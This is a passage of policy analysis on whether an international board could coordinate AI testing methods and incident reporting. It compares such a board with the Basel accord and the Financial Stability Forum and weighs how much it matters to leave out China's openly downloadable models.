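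A board backed by trade restrictions looks out of reach while the two governments are using such restrictions against each other, but one that compares testing methods and shares incident reports would require little more than they have already offered each other. The bilateral talks could be its starting point, just as the Anglo-American agreement of 1987 led to the Basel accord. They could also replace it, because two governments that can talk directly have less need of a committee, and the countries that buy their models would then be left out.

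A board could begin without either country, but it would lack direct authority over most frontier developers. The Financial Stability Forum operated without China for ten years with little harm, because Chinese banks then had a small role in world finance. The absence of China's developers would matter more to an AI board, because anyone can download their models. Britain takes over the G20 presidency after the Miami summit and plans to hold a leaders' summit in Manchester on 27 and 28 November 2027.
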